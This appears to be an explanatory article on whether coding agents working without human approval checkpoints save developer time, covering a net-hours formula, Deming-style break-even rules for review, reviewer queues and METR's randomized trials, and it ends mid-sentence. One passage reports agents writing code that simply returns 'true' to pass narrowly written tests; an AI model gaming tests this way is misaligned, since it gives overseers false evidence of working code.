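# Net productivity of coding agents that act without human checkpoints

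## Coding agents, checkpoints and the hours to be counted

A coding agent is an AI system that works through a software task in many steps. It edits files, runs commands and tests, reads the results and continues until it completes the task or gets stuck. Earlier AI tools for programmers suggested the next few lines of code and waited. With an agent, a developer can hand over a whole task and leave, and can also remove the checkpoints where a person used to approve the work, even the acceptance of the finished change. Whether this saves time depends on the human work that remains, which is easy to leave out of the count. Someone still writes the instructions, reads the result, discards part of it and repairs some of the rest weeks later.

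### From a task to merged code

A software project keeps its files in a repository, which also records every change. Developers work on a branch, a parallel copy of the files, so that unfinished changes do not affect the main version their colleagues build on. Each saved set of changes is called a commit.

The language model inside an agent cannot read or edit these files by itself. A surrounding program gives it tools for searching, editing and running commands, carries out its tool calls, and returns the output to it. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides the resulting loop into gathering context, acting and verifying. Given the instruction "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. These tests are small programs that call the code and check whether it behaves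 as its developers expect. They let an agent correct its mistakes without human supervision, though they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

Some agents run on a developer's own machine while the developer watches. Others run elsewhere, such as the one sold by the code-hosting company GitHub. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a developer assigns it an issue (a written bug report or request), and the agent starts a temporary machine, explores the repository, changes the code on its own branch, runs the tests and can then open a pull request. Sessions last at most 59 minutes. A team can also set the agent to start on a schedule or whenever someone files a new issue, in which case no person launches the run.

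A pull request is a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it is merged, or accepted into the main code. Each pull request has its own page, which GitHub's *Pull requests* describes as showing the changed lines, the automated test results, the comments and any approvals still missing. Code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change, happens on that page. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that the purpose of this process is to catch bugs before they reach the main branch and to keep a record of what changed and why.

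If a merged change turns out badly, the team can revert it by making a later change that undoes it. In the simple case described in GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*, a developer presses a button to create a new pull request with the opposite edits, then merges it. If the reversal conflicts with other changes, the developer may have to undo individual commits instead. A revert restores only the code, so it doesn't bring back customer records that the faulty version deleted.

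### Four places to stop

A checkpoint is a point where work stops until a person approves it. A coding agent's work has four checkpoints: the single action, the plan, the merge and the release.

The earliest checkpoint is the approval of single actions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's agent in Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Manual mode used to be the default, but as of November 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in "auto" mode, where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Auto mode therefore removes most of this human checkpoint. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review on sensitive operations.

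The same agent has a plan mode. It reads the code, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, and normally it cannot edit the source until the developer approves. The developer can then let it run in auto mode, approve the plan but check each edit, or send the plan back. One approval may cover dozens of actions. (Anthropic also uses the word "checkpoint", for the snapshots of files that let a user undo an agent's edits. Those snapshots do not stop the work, and the word does not have that sense here.)

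A repository's settings determine whether a person must review a change before it is merged. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that administrators can require a certain number of approving reviews and, separately, require that chosen automated tests pass. If a team requires the tests but no reviews and turns on automatic merging, a change must pass a gate at the merge but can get through without a human checkpoint.

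Release, the step that puts merged code in front of users, works similarly. A team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers, one of whom must approve, or impose a delay of up to 30 days. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* notes that a team can also hand the approval to an outside monitoring service. So if a pipeline diagram has an "approval" box at each of the four places, a person may be approving at all of them or at none.

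### Unattended and unread

A coding agent can run without any approval prompts and still have a developer review its work before it is merged. GitHub's cloud agent usually works this way. Training material from Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, describes the agent as a way to hand off well-scoped changes of low to medium complexity. In the process it describes, the agent opens a draft pull request, and the developer reviews it, asks for changes and approves it.

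*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a different arrangement at the software company StrongDM, where one team's rules forbid people to write or review code. Tests alone were not enough, because the agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that returns "true" to pass a narrowly written test. The team therefore wrote scenarios, end-to-end descriptions of what a user does, and often stored them outside the repository. An AI model then helped to judge what fraction of the attempts would satisfy the user. The team also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Jira so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Willison (2026), a programmer who had seen a demonstration, called this level of automation the "Dark Factory", a label he took from Dan Shapiro. The case shows that a team can work this way, but McCarthy gives no hours saved and no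 defect rate, so it does not show whether net productivity improves.

"Vibe coding" falls between these two. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as checking generated software by running it rather than reading the code. The person is involved as a user of the program.

Most research covers work that somebody reviewed, partly because researchers need a human decision to study. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) began with 11,048 agent pull requests in well-known open-source projects and dropped the 1,249 that had drawn no human comment. That rule is sensible for a study of why people accept or reject changes, but the remaining 9,799 provide no information about code that nobody discussed. Such code is not rare. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no review record for 61% of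 33,596 agent pull requests, although a missing record does not prove that nobody looked.

The usage data in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) come from about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session and 20% of the execution decisions, and each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent. The analysis excludes non-interactive runs, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. The findings may not apply to those runs, since a person steering a session can stop a bad run early.

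### Net hours

The following account puts all the human work on one line:

net hours = a·H − (S + W + R + F)

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | hours the developer would need to write the change by hand | 4.0 |
| a | share of the agent's runs that the team accepts | 0.7 |
| S | hours spent instructing the agent | 0.4 |
| W | hours spent watching it and answering its prompts | 0.2 |
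| R | hours spent on review and correction | 0.9 |
| F | expected hours of later repair | 0.3 |

The formula is the time a task takes by hand, H, minus the average time it takes with the agent. With the agent, the team spends S + W + R + F on an average run. In the share of cases where it rejects the result, 1 − a, a developer then spends another H doing the task by hand. S, W, R and F are averages over every run, including rejected ones, because time spent reading a result counts even if the team rejects it.

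In the example, accepted work replaces an average of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 hours of writing per task. Instructing, watching, reviewing and repairing take 1.8 hours, so the net saving is 1.0 hour. Reporting only that the agent did a four-hour job would suggest a saving of 4 hours. Ten such tasks would take 40 hours by hand. With the agent they take 30 hours, made up of 18 hours of instructing, watching, reviewing and repairing and 12 hours to redo the three tasks that failed.

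The saving is the difference between two larger numbers, so modest changes in either can eliminate it. The team would gain nothing if it accepted 45% of runs instead of 70%, or if review took 1.9 hours instead of 0.9, with the other terms fixed in each case. With the same overheads, it would lose 1.1 hours on a job that takes one hour by hand. A reviewer would review a small change faster than a large one, but some of the overhead does not shrink with the task.

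Adding or removing a checkpoint moves hours between these terms. An approval prompt adds to W and a merge review adds to R. Both are meant to reduce F, and each is worth having when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the time it takes. StrongDM's engineers do no code review, but any time they spend on scenarios and imitation services counts toward S, spread over the runs that use them.

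F is the hardest term to observe, because the repair comes later and may fall to someone who never saw the original pull request. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) traces follow-up fixes to merged agent pull requests and compares their frequency with a human baseline. This gives a rate, which someone still has to convert into hours. A revert is quick to perform but adds substantially to F, because the job then has to start again. If one run in twenty ends in a revert and a four-hour rewrite, the rewrites alone add an average of 0.2 hours per run to F.

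H counts only the time spent writing code by hand, but handwritten code also needs review and repair. If a colleague would have reviewed the handwritten version anyway, only the extra review and repair should count against the agent, and the one hour in the example is too low. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have done the task by hand. GitHub recommends its agent for "nice to have" issues that linger on the backlog and for work that a team would otherwise not start. On such tasks the agent frees no hours. The team spends S, W, R and F to increase its output, which may be well worth the time.

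### Other things that go by the name of productivity

Elapsed time is the measure most often mistaken for developer hours. An agent may work for fifty minutes while the developer does something else, and its pull request may then wait until the next afternoon for a reviewer. Such a change takes a day and a half to complete but perhaps two hours of human attention. Conversely, five agents running in parallel can finish a project sooner but produce more for people to read than one developer would have.

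The quantity of code is easier to count but less relevant. Michels and colleagues collect such figures from large companies. Google's chief executive reported in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, and the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. These figures show adoption, but they don't measure R, the time engineers spend approving the code, or H, since nobody knows how much of that code people would have written.

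Anthropic estimated the value of the output by asking what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimate rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The company treats these prices as coarse and uses them to compare tasks rather than as dollar amounts. It also cannot see whether anyone went on to use the code, and discarded code is no gain even if its estimated price is high.

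The formula counts hours, so it omits the money spent on running the agent. That cost may be small for most tasks, but Michels and colleagues describe three developers who ran about a hundred agents at once in May 2026 and owed roughly $1.3 million for thirty days. McCarthy offers $1,000 a day per engineer as a yardstick and says anyone spending less has "room for improvement". Assuming an hour of an engineer's time costs $100, that spending needs to yield ten net hours a day to break even. That is more than a working day, so the spending has to be justified by work that the engineer would never have had time to do.

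Studies that measure different items on this list can seem to contradict each other when they do not. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different markers of productivity or related concepts. A typical paper used about five. "Task completion time" alone covered stopwatch readings, percentage estimates, agreement with a survey statement and remarks in interviews. Time to review also differs from time to merge, because a merge can come long after the approval. Of the three available results on time to review, one showed an increase, one a decrease and one no significant change.

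Results differed by type of marker. Among results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative; among objective measurements, 55% were positive and 14% negative. Part of that gap may come from the questionnaires. Someone who disagrees with "my productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that it made no difference or that it did harm, and the questionnaire doesn't show which. Wittig and colleagues counted only the direction of each result, not its size, and took several results from some papers, so they call their statistical comparison exploratory. Their corpus is good evidence about how researchers measure productivity, but it consists mostly of studies from 2023 to 2025 of assistants used with a developer at the keyboard, so it is weak evidence about what an unattended agent saves today.

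Michels and colleagues make a similar argument with three well-known numbers: 26% more tasks completed per week in one set of field experiments, a 19% slowdown in a randomized trial, and a 441% rise in code-review time in data from company systems. They argue that the numbers are consistent once measure, scope and time horizon are the same. In the terms used here, the first counts output, the second times a developer on a task, and the third concerns R, or only elapsed time if the clock runs while a pull request sits unread. All three could be true of one company in one month, but that possibility doesn't show that they are, and the studies also tested different generations of models. Michels and colleagues also conjecture that the gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse in mature codebases, but they acknowledge that no study in their corpus was designed to test this.

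## When a checkpoint is worth its cost

A checkpoint takes time on every change but saves later repair only on the few in which the checker finds a serious fault. A team can estimate how much repair time those faults must take for the checkpoint to be worthwhile.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the chance that a change contains a serious fault, and L the hours the fault costs if it escapes. With no checkpoint, each change carries an expected loss of p·L. With a checkpoint, every change costs c, the checker's time, plus w, the cost of waiting for the checker. The checker catches a share d of the serious faults, and each of those takes r hours to fix on the spot. The rest still cost L. The expected cost per change becomes

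c + w + p·d·r + p·(1 − d)·L

This is less than p·L, so the checkpoint pays, when

p·d·(L − r) > c + w

The left side is the value of the check, and therefore the most time a team should spend on it.

Suppose that one change in twenty has a serious fault, the checker catches 30% of those faults, and each takes an hour to fix at the checkpoint. If an escaped fault takes 10 hours to deal with, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.3 × 9 = 0.135 hours per change, or about 8 minutes. If it takes 200 hours, the check saves 0.05 × 0.3 × 199 hours, or about 3 hours. A half-hour review therefore loses about 22 minutes per change in the first case, even if nobody waits for it, and gains about two and a half hours in the second.

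The rule also helps determine how long a review should last. Suppose L is 200 hours and a second half hour of reading raises the catch rate from 30% to 35%. The extra five points save an average of 0.05 × 0.05 × 199 hours, or just under 30 minutes, so the second half hour takes slightly more time than it saves. The first half hour saves about six times as much time as it takes.

Approval prompts need to be much quicker than reviews because each covers only a small part of the risk. If each action in a run of fifty has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious fault, the run has nearly a 5% chance of at least one. With the other figures unchanged, a single prompt is worth about 10 seconds when L is 10 hours and three and a half minutes when L is 200 hours.

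The formula leaves out false alarms. If a checker wrongly sends back one sound change in ten and each false alarm wastes an hour, the average loss is nearly 6 minutes per change. That would use up most of the 8 minutes the check was worth at L = 10.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers face the same choice when parts arrive from a supplier. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese managers and engineers from 1950, gives a rule for it in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his *Out of the Crisis*.

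He writes k1 for the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 for the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting an assembly that failed because of a bad part. The average cost of finding a good replacement among the supplier's spares is k. If a fraction p of the parts is bad, inspection costs k1 + p·k per part. Skipping it costs p·(k2 + k), because the factory then finds the bad parts only when assemblies fail. Inspection therefore costs k1 − p·k2 more per part than skipping it, so the factory should inspect every part if p is above k1/k2 and none if p is below it.

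Inspecting only some parts is never cheaper than the better of these two options. If the factory inspects a fraction f, the average cost, leaving out the small cost of replacements, is f·k1 + (1 − f)·p·k2. This is linear in f, so its minimum is at f = 0 or f = 1.

This is the break-even rule for a perfect and instant check. With d = 1, w = 0, c = k1, r = k and L = k2 + k, the condition p·d·(L − r) > c + w reduces to p·k2 > k1.

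Deming describes a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought. Each test cost 30 cents, and replacing a bad circuit later cost 100 times as much, so testing would have saved money only if more than one circuit in 100 were bad. About 1.5 in 10,000 were. The company was losing 29.6 cents per circuit. For a set with 60 circuits, the loss was almost 10% of the manufacturing cost.

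In another case, from a bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so a check that caught every error would save money at any error rate above 1 in 2,000. The department made at least one error per 1,000 transactions, and Deming concluded that it should check them all. He then adds that a checker may find only half the errors, or two in three at best. If the check finds a share d of the errors, the threshold rises from k1/k2 to k1/(d·k2). At d = 0.5 it becomes 1 in 1,000, so with one error per 1,000 transactions the check only breaks even.

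Deming also assumes that a final test will expose every bad part before the product leaves the factory, so k2 is only the cost of a repair. Software has no such test, so some faults reach users. Deming writes that once a defect reaches a customer, the repair is only a small part of the cost, and that the loss of future business can be enormous and is impossible to estimate. For the same reason, L can be uncertain by a factor of ten.

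When fault rates vary between changes, reviewing only the riskier ones can gain more time than reviewing everything. Suppose p averages 0.05, L is 40 hours, and d and r are as before. A review then saves 35 minutes on average and takes 30, so reviewing everything gains 5 minutes per change. If half the changes have a 9% chance of a serious fault and the other half 1%, reviewing only the riskier half gains about 17 minutes per change, averaged over all changes.

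To do that, the team has to know which half is which. Deming notes that a factory could apply his rule lot by lot if it knew each lot's fault rate in advance, but it doesn't. A software team has some information about each change, such as which files it touches, how large it is and whether it alters stored data, but still has to find out how well these predict faults.

When fault rates swing unpredictably to either side of the threshold, Deming recommends rules by Joyce Orsini:

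| Cost of a late repair | What to inspect |
|---|---|
| at least 1,000 times the cost of inspection | everything |
| from 10 to 1,000 times | a sample of 200, then the rest if the sample contains a bad part |
| less than 10 times | nothing |

The middle rule suits an agent that makes the same edit in 2,000 files, because a person could read 200 of the edits before deciding about the rest. It doesn't suit 2,000 unrelated changes, because a reviewer who finds that a fix to a login page is sound learns little about a fix to the billing code.

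Deming also warns that "don't inspect" does not apply to people who don't know their fault rate. They need records showing that the rate is reliably below the threshold, and such records take a long time to build up when faults are rare. If one part in 5,000 is bad, an inspector has to examine about 80,000 parts to find 16 bad ones, and the estimated fault rate still has a standard error of 25%. If one in twenty of a software team's changes has a serious fault and reviewers catch 30% of those faults, the team would have to review more than 1,000 changes to catch 16. By then it may well have switched to a newer model with a different fault rate.

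### Waiting for a reviewer

Deming's inspectors take up parts as they arrive, but a pull request often waits for a reviewer who has other work. The simplest model of this wait has one reviewer, changes that arrive at random, and reviews of widely varying length. If the reviewer is busy a fraction u of the time, the average wait before a review starts is u/(1 − u) times the average review length. That is 3 times the average review length when the reviewer is busy 75% of the time, and 9 times at 90%.

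A reviewer goes from 75% to 90% busy with only 20% more work. For someone who has eight hours a day for half-hour reviews, that means going from 12 pull requests a day to a little over 14. The average wait grows from an hour and a half to four and a half hours.

Two reviewers who share a queue have shorter average waits, about 1.3 and 4.3 review-lengths at the same two levels, but the wait still grows steeply. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), which simulates software teams, checks its two-reviewer queue against a standard approximation and finds the same steep growth. In that approximation, irregular arrivals also lengthen the wait. If agents start on a schedule and open their pull requests in a burst, and the variance of the gaps between arrivals triples as a result, the average wait doubles.

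These are hours on the clock, while w counts only the human hours that the delay uses up. People lose time when they have to recall what a change was for, resolve conflicts with newer code or work around a missing feature. If each hour of delay takes up two minutes of people's time in total, half-hour reviews have a w of 3 minutes in a team that is 75% busy and 9 minutes in one that is 90% busy. With L at 40 hours, the check is worth 35 minutes. It takes 33 minutes of human time in the less busy team and 39 in the busier one, so it is worth doing only in the less busy team.

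The all-or-none rule also fails when changes have to wait for review, because each review lengthens the queue for the rest and the time lost is no longer proportional to the number of reviews. In the busier team, reviewing every change loses about 4 minutes per change. Reviewing two-thirds of them, even if the team picks them at random, keeps the reviewer busy 60% of the time and gains more than 3 minutes per change reviewed. The best policy is then to review only some changes, which under Deming's assumptions can never be better than both reviewing all and reviewing none.

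*Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a related result in a model where AI drafts the work and people check it. AI can reduce the average human time per task and still increase the average wait. When the queue is congested, more time spent examining one draft also means a longer delay for the others, so a team that is short of reviewers may be right to check each draft less carefully.

Company data are consistent with this but don't prove it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by the analytics company Faros AI found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. The average pull request also grew by 154%, so some of the extra review time may have been spent reading code rather than waiting for a reviewer.

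### What the other safeguards leave

Automated tests reduce p by removing some faults before a person looks. They may also reduce d, since the remaining faults are those nobody wrote a test for, and a reviewer may overlook them for the same reason the test writers did. A reviewer catch rate measured before a team had good tests may therefore not hold afterwards.

An AI review before the human one has a similar effect, because the checkpoint's value excludes faults that another safeguard would have stopped anyway. The overlap between what the two reviewers find matters as much as the skill of either. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 changes with 50 serious faults, a human reviewer working alone would find 15. If an AI reviewer goes first and finds 25, including 10 of those 15, the human adds only 5 catches despite being as careful as before, and p·d falls from 0.015 to 0.005. At L = 10 hours,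 the human check is then worth less than 3 minutes instead of 8, and at L = 200 hours it is worth one hour instead of three.

For critical clerical work, Deming recommends that two people do the same calculation separately and a machine compare the results. If each makes one error in 1,000 and they work independently, both err on the same calculation only about once in a million, and even then they rarely make the same error, so the comparison exposes nearly every error. But two AI models with similar training may misread an ambiguous request in the same way, and the AI reviewer then approves the mistake. In that case, a human check keeps more of its value than you would expect from the AI reviewer's overall catch rate.

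An AI reviewer can also decide which changes a person needs to see. Deming describes a similar system in factories, where every part gets a cheap test and only those that fail get the expensive one. If the tests cost 10 cents and $1.20, and 40% of parts fail the first, the factory saves 62 cents per part, about half its testing cost. But he assumes that the factory can set the cheap test so that it never passes a bad part. An AI reviewer can't be guaranteed to catch every fault, so a team has to subtract the cost of the faults the reviewer misses from the saving.

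Rollback, the quick return to an earlier version, reduces L, the average time lost to an escaped fault. If it cuts L from 200 hours to 10, a check that was worth three hours is worth only eight minutes, and the money may be better spent on faster rollback than on more reviewers. But because L is an average, a few disasters can account for most of it. If the loss is 10 hours for 95% of escaped faults and 2,000 hours for the other 5% because they corrupt customer records, L is still about 110 hours and the check is worth more than an hour and a half. Rollback also helps only after somebody notices the fault.

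### Actions that nobody can undo

Guides to building agents often treat irreversible actions as a separate category. Under the escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent asks a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action would exceed its budget, or if the action is irreversible. The agent must therefore ask before any irreversible action, no matter how unlikely an error is or how little harm it would do.

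The break-even rule sometimes gives a different answer. Deleting a temporary file is irreversible, but if the agent can regenerate the file in a minute, L is tiny and a prompt wastes time. Deleting a production database might go wrong only once in 1,000 times, but if the loss is 10,000 hours, a check that catches 30% of the mistakes saves an average of 3 hours per deletion. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) comes closer to this rule by sorting actions by both reversibility and impact. Its fixed rules block dangerous actions, approve low-risk ones, and leave the rest to a person.

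Reversibility also affects when the check should happen. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes approval before an action from review after it. For a reversible edit, the two can be nearly equivalent because r is small either way, and with later review the agent doesn't have to wait. After an irreversible action, such as deleting a database during the run, a reviewer at merge can discover the fault but can't prevent the loss. In the formula, r then equals L, so L − r is zero and the check has no value for that action.

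There is still a case for the categorical rule. Teams are likely to misjudge L most for events they have never experienced, and the categorical rule needs no estimate of L. That also makes it easy to apply, which Deming considers a requirement for any inspection rule. The formula also relies on averages. A company can absorb a hundred 10-hour losses, but if a single loss puts it out of business, it has no later work to offset that loss. It may therefore be sensible to spend more hours on checkpoints than they are expected to save, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back in claims.

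### Checkers whose attention fades

The formula treats d as fixed, but people who approve things all day stop looking closely. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review gets worse when approval requests are too frequent or leave too little time. Each unnecessary prompt therefore takes time and also lowers the catch rate on the prompts that matter.

For instance, an agent might take 100 actions a day that could need approval. Ten of them each have a 5% chance of a serious fault, and the other ninety each have a 0.1% chance. If the developer reviews only the ten risky actions and catches 30% of their faults, that stops 0.15 faults a day. If the developer reviews all 100 and the catch rate falls to 5%, that stops only about 0.03 a day, a fifth as many faults for ten times as many approvals. These figures are invented but not extreme. If the catch rate d falls to zero, the checkpoint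 loses c + w and gains nothing, however large L is.

Teams can raise d without asking for longer reviews. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research on overreliance, which is the acceptance of wrong AI output. People in that research engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. An approval prompt that states the database and the number of rows to be deleted is easier to check than one that shows only a command, and it makes the consequences of an error clearer.

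They can also measure it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes giving approvers materially wrong proposals and recording whether they notice, while the system blocks the test actions from taking effect. It also suggests tracking how long people take to approve and how often they edit or reject. If the rejection rate is near zero, the agent may be very good or the approver may have stopped reading, and planting faults can show which. The estimate is rough, however. With fifty planted faults and a true catch rate of 30%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 17% to 43%. The planted faults also have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

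### Benefits the formula omits

Code review also teaches people about the code. If one review in twenty later saves the reviewer five hours of puzzling over an unfamiliar part of the program, that is worth 15 minutes per review, almost twice the value of catching faults when L is 10 hours. A team can add this benefit to the left side of the rule as a term b:

p·d·(L − r) + b > c + w

The size of b depends on the team. It may be large where engineers have to repair failures at night in code they didn't write, and small for a script that somebody will delete next week. An agent that can reliably explain the code on request would reduce b.

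This kind of learning doesn't require the work to stop. An engineer who reads a change the day after the merge learns as much about the code as one who reads it the day before. So b is a reason to read the code, but it justifies a checkpoint only if people would never read the code without one. The fault rate can also be tracked without a checkpoint. Deming advises factories that have stopped inspecting to keep looking at some of what arrives and to compare it with the supplier's own records. A team that merges agent changes unread could pick a few each week for someone to read closely, which would also show when p had risen enough to bring the checkpoint back.

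## Randomized trials of developer time

Developers choose which tasks to give a coding agent. If those tasks take less time than the others, the agent may have sped them up, or the developers may have picked easy ones. A randomized trial randomly assigns which tasks, or which people, get AI. With enough tasks, those done with and without AI are about equally hard, so a difference in average time is probably an effect of the tool.

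A randomized trial can measure several terms of the net-hours formula at once. If developers record all their time on a task up to the merge, the total includes the time they spend instructing the agent (S), watching it (W), and reading and correcting its code (part of R). It also includes the time they spend doing the task by hand after the agent fails, so researchers don't have to estimate the acceptance rate separately. It omits later repair (F) and the time colleagues spend reviewing the change.

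### The Copilot trials

The early trials tested GitHub Copilot when it mainly suggested code for a developer to accept or ignore. In a 2023 experiment, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot were 56% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that the task is unlike most software work and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. The developers could also see the automatic tests that their server had to pass. Because the server was an exercise, the experiment did not measure the time it takes to get a change through review, fit it into an existing program or repair it later.

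Cui and colleagues studied developers doing their ordinary work and found that those with Copilot produced 26% more pull requests. But a developer who splits one change into two pull requests doubles the count without doing more work. The count also leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing the extra pull requests. If a team goes from 50 a week to 63 and each review takes half an hour, its reviewers need another six and a half hours a week.

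Becker and colleagues list six earlier studies, which found gains of 21% to 65%. Three used artificial tasks. The other three used real work but measured lines of code, commits or pull requests, all of which can rise without any gain in productivity. None timed real tasks that developers had defined before they knew whether they could use AI.

### Sixteen developers in their own repositories

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial of developer time between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who on average had worked on their repository for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The repositories averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards for contributions.

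Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed. They reported their own hours, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

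The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for this slowdown. The developers had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and after the study they estimated that it had saved 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

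For a task that takes two hours by hand, the measured effect is an extra 23 minutes, although the developers believed they had saved 24.

The 19% comes from a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log(forecast) + ε

T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, the forecast is the developer's estimate of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that affects the time. The effect of AI is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19% more time. The equation includes the forecast because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder. Without that correction, the tasks with AI took 34% longer.

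The regression works with proportions, so an increase from 10 minutes to 12 counts as much as one from five hours to six. If AI slowed down many short tasks and sped up a few long ones, the regression could show a slowdown even though the developers saved hours in total.

Becker and colleagues tested the result in several ways. To check the self-reported times, they compared them with screen recordings. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by self-report. Other versions of the regression gave similar estimates, as did an analysis of only the developers who finished every assigned task (21%). The small number of developers is a greater weakness. The published confidence interval already comes within two percentage points of zero, and the interval is somewhat wider when the analysis accounts for chance in which developers took part as well as in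 the tasks.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labeled screen recordings of 74 tasks at a resolution of about ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. The share of time with no screen activity also rose somewhat.

Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. On a task that lasts 2 hours and 23 minutes, that is 13 minutes of review and cleanup and 6 minutes of waiting. Without either, the task would still have taken about 4 minutes longer than doing it by hand. The developers also spent time writing prompts and making attempts that failed.

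The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. When they rejected a change, they tried a different prompt or gave up on it. One developer described spending at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undoing all the changes and writing the solution by hand. All of the developers said they had to modify the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three-quarters said they read every line.

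Some of the slowdown probably comes from how well the developers knew their code. They lost more time on the kinds of task they had done before. One said that no agent could do better than he could on a specialized part of the code he maintained. Another, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at steps such as a commit), thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. The agents also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it.

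Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the repositories, the unreliability of the AI's output, and the unwritten knowledge the work required. They warn that the trial was too small to establish any of these firmly. A single developer could change the result for a subgroup. The only developer initially thought to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours appeared to work faster with it, which suggested that others would speed up with practice. A second developer then reported having had over 100 hours of experience before the study began. Adding that person's tasks moved the estimate for experienced users from a time saving of about 25% to roughly zero.

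The trial provides little evidence about the work required after a change is written. After review, developers spent an additional 15 minutes on average on each change made with AI and an additional 9 minutes on each change made without it. The difference is not statistically significant, and the main result already includes this time. Nobody recorded how long the reviewers took or whether the code needed repairs months later.

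The developers watched the work, read the code and could take over at any moment, so the trial did not test unattended agents. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, so the models are now many generations old. Becker and colleagues said at the time that better models might well speed up the same developers on the same repositories.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The correlation between the developers' forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. They misjudged only how AI affected the time a task took.

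That effect is harder for the developers themselves to see, because someone who finishes a task in two and a half hours with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. They may also mistake easier work for faster work. Some participants found that working with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. They may have been willing to work more slowly if the work was easier, which would be a reasonable choice but doesn't explain why they thought they had saved time.

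Developers who don't notice that AI is slowing them down can keep using it. The developers could have stopped at any time, so the loss should have been close to zero if they had noticed the slowdown. A team therefore can't assume that a tool saves time just because the team's developers choose to use it.

The trial shows that experienced developers can be wrong even about whether they saved or lost time, which matters for any survey that asks about it. It measured the gap between perceived and actual time savings for 16 people using one generation of tools, so the error may not always be about 40 percentage points, and some perceived savings may be real.

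### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many open-source developers were already using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned that the results did not reliably measure AI's effect on productivity.

The trial had 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first one. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, and the new recruits' projects included smaller and younger ones. METR gives separate estimates for the returning and the new developers:

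| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 2 h 23 min |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1 h 38 min |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1 h 55 min |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out a slowdown. The evidence of a change since the first trial is slightly stronger. Assuming the first trial's result and the returning developers' result are independent and both have 95% intervals, they differ by about 2.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about one time in 40. But the ten returning developers were not a random selection from the original 16, and their pay and tasks had changed along with the tools.

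The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. This affected the trial in several ways:

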